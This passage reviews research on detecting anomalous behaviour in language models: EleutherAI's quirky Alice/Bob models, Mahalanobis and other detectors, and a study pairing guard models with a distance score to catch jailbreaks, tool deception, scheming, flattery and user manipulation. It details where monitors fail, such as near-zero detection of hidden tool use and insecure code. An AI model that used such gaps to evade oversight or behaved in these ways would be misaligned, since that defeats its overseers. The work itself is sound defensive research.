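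Flagging Bob's questions was much easier than recovering the right answers to them. On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe separated true from false statements with an average AUROC of 0.72. This was higher than the 0.59 for the model's own output, but lower than the 0.80 the model reached on Alice's hard questions. The anomaly detector, which only had to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's, averaged up to 0.94.

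### Easy questions, hard questions and the threshold

After being fitted on Alice's easy questions, the detector had to score Bob's hard questions higher than Alice's hard questions. Both test groups therefore differ from the trusted set. The trusted set contains no hard questions, though including them might seem fairer, because the experiment imitates a situation in which nobody could verify the answers to them.

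AUROC compares the two hard groups only with each other, so it does not measure how far both have moved from the easy questions. Suppose the scores of Alice's easy questions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the builder sets the threshold at 1.64, which 95% of them fall below. Suppose also that the scores of the two hard groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and means 2.2 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.94.

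| Mean score of Alice's hard questions | Mean score of Bob's hard questions | Alice's hard questions flagged | Bob's hard questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 64% | 99% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 5% | 71% |
| −2 | 0.2 | under 0.1% | 7% |

The same detector could thus flag most truthful answers, work fairly well, or miss nearly everything. The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Probes may give less confident outputs on hard questions, which would bring their log-odds closer to the middle of the range and shorten the distance. Their outputs may also differ more from layer to layer, which would lengthen it. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that setting a threshold may be difficult here, and report only AUROC.

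The test also assumes that the model answers the checkable questions with a trustworthy mechanism. Mallen and Belrose point out that a model might instead use one untrustworthy mechanism for all questions, and give wrong answers only where nobody can check them. The trusted set would then include examples of the mechanism that the detector is meant to find, so the hard questions might not look unusual.

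### Results on the quirky models

Mallen and Belrose tried several kinds of probe. Logistic regression fits the probabilities of the two answers directly. Difference-in-means uses the direction from the average activation on false statements to the average on true ones. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects that direction for the covariance of the activations. The scores below are averages over the eight models.

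| Questions | Bob's rule | Logistic regression | Difference-in-means | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if it lies east of Greenwich | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Is this the answer to a science question? (SciQ) | Yes if it appears in the accompanying passage | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
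| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second contains a negation word | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes if the first name is right | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Five arithmetic tasks | Accepts the true result with its first digit raised by one | 0.997 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.998 to 1 |
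| Average over the 11 datasets | | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The twelfth dataset, on city populations, is missing because all its easy questions have the same answer, so a probe can't learn from them to tell one answer from another. Two kinds of probe that learn without answer labels averaged 0.87. They look for a direction that separates statements from their negations. The researchers saw no significant differences between the eight models.

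In a revised version of the paper, the best probes average 0.95, and logistic regression scores 0.85 on capitals, 0.83 on SciQ and 0.78 on authors. It is still weakest on these three because the models behaved almost the same for Bob as for Alice. On hard questions about capitals, the model's output separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.86 in both contexts. The AUROC on authors was 0.68 in both, and on SciQ it was 0.95 for Alice and 0.92 for Bob. If a model answers Bob's questions much as it answers Alice's, there may be no anomalous mechanism to detect, and a low score is only weak evidence against the detector.

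The near-perfect scores on arithmetic are harder to interpret. On modular addition, where the model computes a remainder after division by 113, the output's AUROC against the truth was only 0.59 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob, yet the detector scored 1 with every supervised probe. The arithmetic datasets also contain wrong results that both Alice and Bob should reject. The two rules give the same answer on those questions, so different layers need not encode different answers, but the detector apparently separated these questions too.

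The probes' outputs must therefore contain some other information about the context, and the name itself is an obvious candidate. The name comes at the end of the arithmetic prompts, just before the point where the probes take their activations, but at the beginning of the SciQ prompts, before a passage of text. Its position cannot explain everything, because the questions about capitals and hemispheres have almost the same wording but quite different scores. Still, a detector that detected only the absence of "Alice" would pass this test perfectly, so Johnston and colleagues later repeated it with many different names.

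### Why the subtraction stopped helping

Mallen and Belrose also tried the modification that had helped Bai and colleagues, and it made detection slightly worse. In the revised version of the paper, average AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.90 with logistic regression and from 0.95 to 0.89 with LDA. More than half of the fall for logistic regression came from the dataset about implication and contradiction, where AUROC dropped from 0.993 to 0.71. On capitals, SciQ and authors it fell by only 0.03 or 0.04. Johnston and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a version of the score performed poorly compared with the plain distance, so they did not pursue it, and they give no figures.

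It is not certain that Mallen and Belrose tested the same score. They describe the modification as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, whereas Bai and colleagues subtract one squared distance from another. The two operations are very different. In the two-feature example, removing the diagonal from $\Sigma$ leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and using the inverse of this matrix in the distance formula gives $2x_1x_2/0.9$.

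| Point | Plain squared distance | Bai's score | Diagonal removed from $\Sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 20 | 18 | −2.2 |
| $(2,2)$ | 4.2 | −3.8 | 8.9 |
| $(3,3)$ | 9.5 | −8.5 | 20 |

Removing the diagonal gives $(1,-1)$ a negative squared distance, which makes no sense. It makes some principal variances negative whenever the features are correlated, because the principal variances of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is now zero. It also reverses Bai's ranking, putting the point that breaks the correlation at the bottom.

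It is unclear from the paper which calculation produced the results. Bai's formula seems more likely, because a score that ranks broken correlations last would probably have done much worse than 0.90. But that inference assumes that Bob's questions break the correlations between layers.

If Mallen and Belrose did use Bai's formula, their features may explain the lower AUROC. The log-odds from different layers are likely to share one dominant direction, along which all the probes become more or less confident of "true" together. Suppose there are 32 layers, with a variance of 20 along the shared direction and a total variance of 12 spread evenly over the other 31 directions. If the features are Gaussian, the plain squared distance of normal questions has a standard deviation of 8. An anomaly that adds 20 to this distance through the other 31 directions therefore raises the score by 2.5 standard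 deviations.

Under Bai's formula, the shared direction has a weight of −0.95 instead of 0.05. The formula's subtraction removes noise when features are uncorrelated, but it adds noise here because the features are correlated. Ordinary variation between confident and uncertain questions now dominates the score and raises its standard deviation to about 27. The same anomaly adds only about 12, less than half a standard deviation.

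No one has tested this explanation on the quirky models. One weakness is that the subtraction improved detection on raw activations at every layer Bai and colleagues examined, even though raw activations can also have a few dominant directions. Their anomalies were unusual requests, whereas Mallen and Belrose's were ordinary questions with a different name attached, so the different results may be due to the task as much as the features.

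## Testing the detector on new names, models and tasks

EleutherAI's first result was an average AUROC of up to 0.95, but a detector could have succeeded just by checking whether a prompt contained "Alice". In a real deployment, the trigger for anomalous behaviour would probably be much subtler.

### Sixteen names for each persona

The researchers replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones, and finetuned the language model Mistral 7B on the new prompts. The trusted set contains easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the other 12 names of each kind. Normal and anomalous test questions now both have names that are new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates an anomaly.

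Detectors built on probes did significantly worse with the extra names, although EleutherAI had thought they might be relatively unaffected because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name. For the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, Johnston and colleagues report that the extra names made detection worse, or no better, on every dataset except modular addition. They think this supports their suspicion that the name had been revealing which inputs were anomalous.

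That is probably right, but the new names also move normal test questions further from the trusted set, because the two no longer share the name "Alice". This could lower AUROC even for a detector that had never used the shortcut.

### Which features and which score

The researchers also used the occasion to compare many detectors. Besides raw activations, they tried features from attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer would change if one of its components behaved differently. Take an attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, with output $o_h$ on this question and $\bar o_h$ on average. Let $s$ be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". The estimated effect of replacing the head's output with its average is

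$$\Delta_h \approx (\bar o_h - o_h)^\top \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_h}.$$

Doing this for every head gives a short list of effects per layer, and one can fit a Gaussian to these lists as before. "Probe-shift" features measure how much the same replacements change the output of a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

The main alternative to the Mahalanobis distance was the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted examples around an input with the density around its nearest neighbours. It doesn't assume that the activations follow a single Gaussian distribution.

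EleutherAI's published averages are not quite comparable, because those for attribution and probe-shift features include an easy dataset, squaring, that is missing from the activation results. The table therefore averages over the nine datasets that all the methods share, using scores combined across layers.

| Features | Score | Average AUROC on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.871 |
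| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.839 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.836 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.835 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.790 |

The simplest method did best, though its lead on one model was small. Joining the attribution features to the activations lowered the average to 0.850.

Combining the layers' scores greatly improved detection. On the population dataset, the distance's AUROC averaged 0.635 across single layers but reached 1.000 with the scores combined. On hemispheres, it rose from 0.821 to 0.988. A builder could instead use the best single layer, but finding it takes examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI chose its "best" layers by their AUROC on the test data, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

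### Using the unlabelled test batch

All the scores in the table are for online detectors, which have access only to trusted data before they evaluate a new question. Offline detectors can also use the whole test batch, without labels. The best offline detector, the "quantum entropy" score, averaged 0.936 on the same nine datasets.

It starts by whitening the activations with the trusted mean and covariance, which turns each input into a vector $z$. If the test batch were just like the trusted set, its whitened covariance matrix $C$ would be close to the identity. Any direction with a variance well above one is a direction in which the test batch varies unusually, perhaps because it mixes normal and anomalous inputs. The score gives such directions more weight:

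$$Q = e^{\alpha C}, \qquad \text{score}(z) = \frac{z^\top Q z}{\operatorname{tr} Q}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of features. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the direction with the most excess variance. Apart from how $\alpha$ is scaled, the formula comes from SPECTRE, a 2021 defence against poisoned training data.

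Suppose there are 1,000 whitened features, and half of a large test batch is anomalous, shifted by four standard deviations along one direction. The shift adds 16 to the squared distance, which has a standard deviation of 45 among normal inputs, so the plain distance has an AUROC of only 0.60. However, the batch has a variance of about 5 in that direction and about 1 in all the others, and a score that identifies the high-variance direction reaches an AUROC above 0.99.

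If only 1% of the batch were anomalous, the variance would be about 1.16, which sampling noise could easily hide. Anomalies are not rare in the quirky test sets, which favours the method. It also depends on the anomaly being the largest source of excess variance, but hard questions may also vary in unusual ways. EleutherAI found that this condition held on population questions. In a middle layer, the top principal component separated Bob's questions from Alice's, while the second showed the difference between easy and hard questions.

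The gains came on tasks where the plain distance had been weak. AUROC rose from 0.687 to 0.975 on sentiment and from 0.568 to 0.814 on natural language inference (NLI), the task about implication and contradiction. On SciQ, the science questions, it rose only from 0.595 to 0.637.

### Two averages for the same detector

Johnston and colleagues report an average of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral instead of 0.871, which puts it behind the local outlier factor at 0.846. A different choice of datasets does not seem to explain the discrepancy, because their detailed results for the distance cover the same nine datasets and both publications give the same average for the local outlier factor.

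The Mahalanobis distance's average over single layers on population questions is 0.635 in the earlier results and 0.867 in the later ones, while the figures for the local outlier factor are unchanged. The researchers must have recomputed the distance, perhaps with other layers or a different covariance estimate, but neither text gives a reason. The order of the two scores on Mistral therefore deserves little weight.

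### A second model

The researchers held out Llama 3.1 8B to check methods developed with Mistral. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance had an average score of 0.741 and the local outlier factor 0.762. The table shows the distance's score on each dataset alongside the earlier Mistral results. The last two columns matter for the explanations below.

| Dataset | Llama, average layer | Llama, layers combined | Mistral, layers combined | Llama learned both behaviours | Labels flip from easy to hard |
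|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.867 to 0.936 | 0.964 to 1.000 | 1.000 (four tasks) | Yes | No |
| Population | 0.504 | 0.491 | 1.000 | Yes | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.532 | 0.541 | 0.687 | Yes | No |
| NLI | 0.525 | 0.532 | 0.568 | No | No |
| Hemisphere | 0.513 | 0.517 | 0.988 | No | No |
| SciQ | 0.419 | 0.365 | 0.595 | No | Yes |

The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.741, but no dataset scored close to that. It was almost perfect on arithmetic, with a mean of 0.993, and at chance on everything else, with a mean of 0.489. Using the test batch did not solve this. The quantum entropy score, which does use it, reached 0.789 on sentiment but stayed below 0.63 on the other four non-arithmetic datasets.

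### Did Llama learn to be quirky?

One possibility is that there was little to detect. EleutherAI measured how strongly each model had learned the two behaviours, using questions on which Alice and Bob should give opposite answers. Write $L_{AB}$ for the model's loss, a measure of its error, when an Alice prompt is marked against Bob's answers, and likewise for the other combinations. The quirkiness coefficient is the smaller of

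$$L_{AB} - L_{AA} \quad\text{and}\quad L_{BA} - L_{BB}.$$

A value below zero means that at least one persona fits the other's answers better than its own. This happened with Llama on SciQ, NLI and hemispheres. Those three datasets are hardly a fair test, and without them Llama's average rises to 0.857.

On the two remaining tasks, population and sentiment, Llama did learn to answer differently for the two personas, but the detector still could not separate them. EleutherAI found this discouraging because it suggests that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods do not reliably detect.

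The detector also failed in the other direction. On modular addition, the distance had an AUROC of 0.955 at one layer, even though Mistral did not learn distinct behaviour on that task, according to Johnston and colleagues. The model may have applied Bob's rule internally, but too inaccurately for it to show in the answers. Or it may have represented which group a name belonged to without using that information. In that case, the detector was still picking up the persona rather than the method of answering, even with unfamiliar names.

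The rest of the data cannot show whether the distance detects unusual reasoning or just Bob-like names. On Mistral, it averaged 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ. A good detector of unusual reasoning should flag both kinds of question, but a detector of Bob-like names would too.

### How far apart the personas are

EleutherAI had more success predicting detection from the activations themselves. For each layer, the researchers computed

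$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the two means are the average activations on Alice's and Bob's test questions, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of both groups together. With equally large groups, $S/4$ is the share of the variance that comes from the difference between the personas. A separation of 0.1 thus corresponds to 2.5% of the variance, and 0.01 to 0.25%.

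Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Between those values, AUROC rose along an S-shaped curve.

An idealised calculation gives nearly the same thresholds. Both models have 4,096 activations per layer. If these were independent Gaussians with equal variance, and the normal test questions had the same distribution as the trusted set, the Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of about 0.62 at a separation of 0.01, 0.83 at 0.03 and over 0.99 at 0.1. Even at 0.01, the two means would be more than six standard deviations apart, so a classifier that used only the direction between them could separate the personas almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance does worse because it also includes the noise from the other 4,095 directions.

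EleutherAI noted a few Mistral layers with good detection despite low separation $S$. Real activations have very unequal variances across directions, which may explain some of these exceptions. A small shift in a direction where trusted activations barely vary adds little to $S$ but a lot to the Mahalanobis distance.

Llama's low scores largely reflect its lower separation than Mistral's, but this does not explain why the personas were closer together in Llama. Computing the separation $S$ also requires examples of Bob, which someone building a detector would not have. The closest substitute that doesn't require them was the variance of the model's outputs, which accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation. Separation in the outputs predicted it no better, so a model's behaviour can change a lot while its activations change very little.

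### When the labels flip

In SciQ, the answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. Johnston and colleagues did not intend this, but kept the dataset to see how the detectors would perform on it.

The flip could push AUROC below 0.5. Activations often encode whether a statement is true, so Alice's test questions, which are nearly all false, are far from the trusted set. Bob accepts some of the false answers because they appear in the accompanying passage. His questions may therefore produce activations closer to the trusted ones and get lower anomaly scores.

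Some of the Mistral results fit this account. When EleutherAI measured the distance only along the top principal components, AUROC was 0.496 on SciQ questions where the two personas agree and 0.195 where they disagree. The account fits Llama less well because Llama barely learned Bob's rule on this dataset.

A flip does not always ruin detection, though. The population labels go from entirely "true" to entirely "false" for Alice, but Mistral's detector was still perfect on them. The difference between the personas on that model was apparently large enough to detect despite the change in the answers.

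### More elaborate detectors

EleutherAI tried two more flexible descriptions of the trusted activations on Llama, and neither beat the Gaussian, which suggests that the Gaussian is not the weak point. Both used a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one. Scoring inputs by the flow's own density gave an average of 0.581. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the reshaped activations gave 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for raw activations.

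The other was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Counting the features that were never active on trusted data also gave 0.737. The results from these counts correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis results, so the two methods tended to work well or poorly on the same datasets and layers.

This suggests that the problem lies more in the activations than in the shape of the Gaussian. However, the test was limited, because EleutherAI had trained both networks on the original Llama rather than its quirky versions, and used them at only two layers.

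Attribution features gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60 between their local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On NLI with Mistral, they scored 0.925, compared with 0.568 for the distance on activations. On sentiment with Llama, probe-shift features scored 0.741, compared with 0.541. But these features usually did worse than the distance on activations, and nothing indicated in advance when to prefer them.

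The detectors may also have used features from the wrong components. With matched Alice and Bob prompts, EleutherAI traced much of the switch between personas on several datasets to a connection between the MLPs in two late layers, where an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Features based on attention heads could not have revealed this connection. Finding it required known examples of Bob, which a detector would not have.

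After the Llama results, EleutherAI made this line of work a lower priority, unless a substantially new idea came up.

### Monitoring conversations for misbehaviour

The distance has been more useful as a supplement to another monitor. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. A guard model may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data. The researchers trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven.

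They fitted the Gaussian to the guard model's activations on safe training conversations, taking the final layer at the last token. The combined monitor adds the two scores:

$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda M.$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ as high as they could without losing any recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they needed no examples of the new failures. They also tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. This setup is OOD detection, not MAD, because the guard model takes a finished conversation as input and doesn't use the activations of the model that misbehaved.

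The table shows the share of bad conversations that each monitor caught, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary safe ones. The underlying model is Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing tools or tool errors | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
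| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard alone and 44.8% with the distance, because they also count a test set of familiar unsafe conversations. The improvement is similar with or without that set, and it compares well with the gain from using a larger guard model. With both extra scores, a guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 29.9% on the seven failures, while a 32-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 28.5%.

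The Mahalanobis distance improved detection of every failure, but tool deception and insecure code still went almost undetected. Feng and colleagues note that the relative gains were largest for the failures whose activations lay furthest from the familiar ones. Some of those gains, such as the one on insecure code, started from a detection rate of zero. The largest gain in percentage points was on jailbreaks.

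The results also depended heavily on which activations the researchers used. With activations from the original Gemma, before its training as a guard, the average over the seven failures was 32.1%, hardly better than the guard alone. The gain from adding the distance also depended on the threshold. By the published averages, it was only about one percentage point when the monitor could flag 0.5% of safe conversations, but about 12 points when it could flag 2%.

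These are false-alarm rates on familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut this to 7.6%, with no loss in average recall. A few examples can have this effect because they add variance in directions where the trusted activations had almost none. This fix works only for kinds of harmless input that someone has already noticed and checked.
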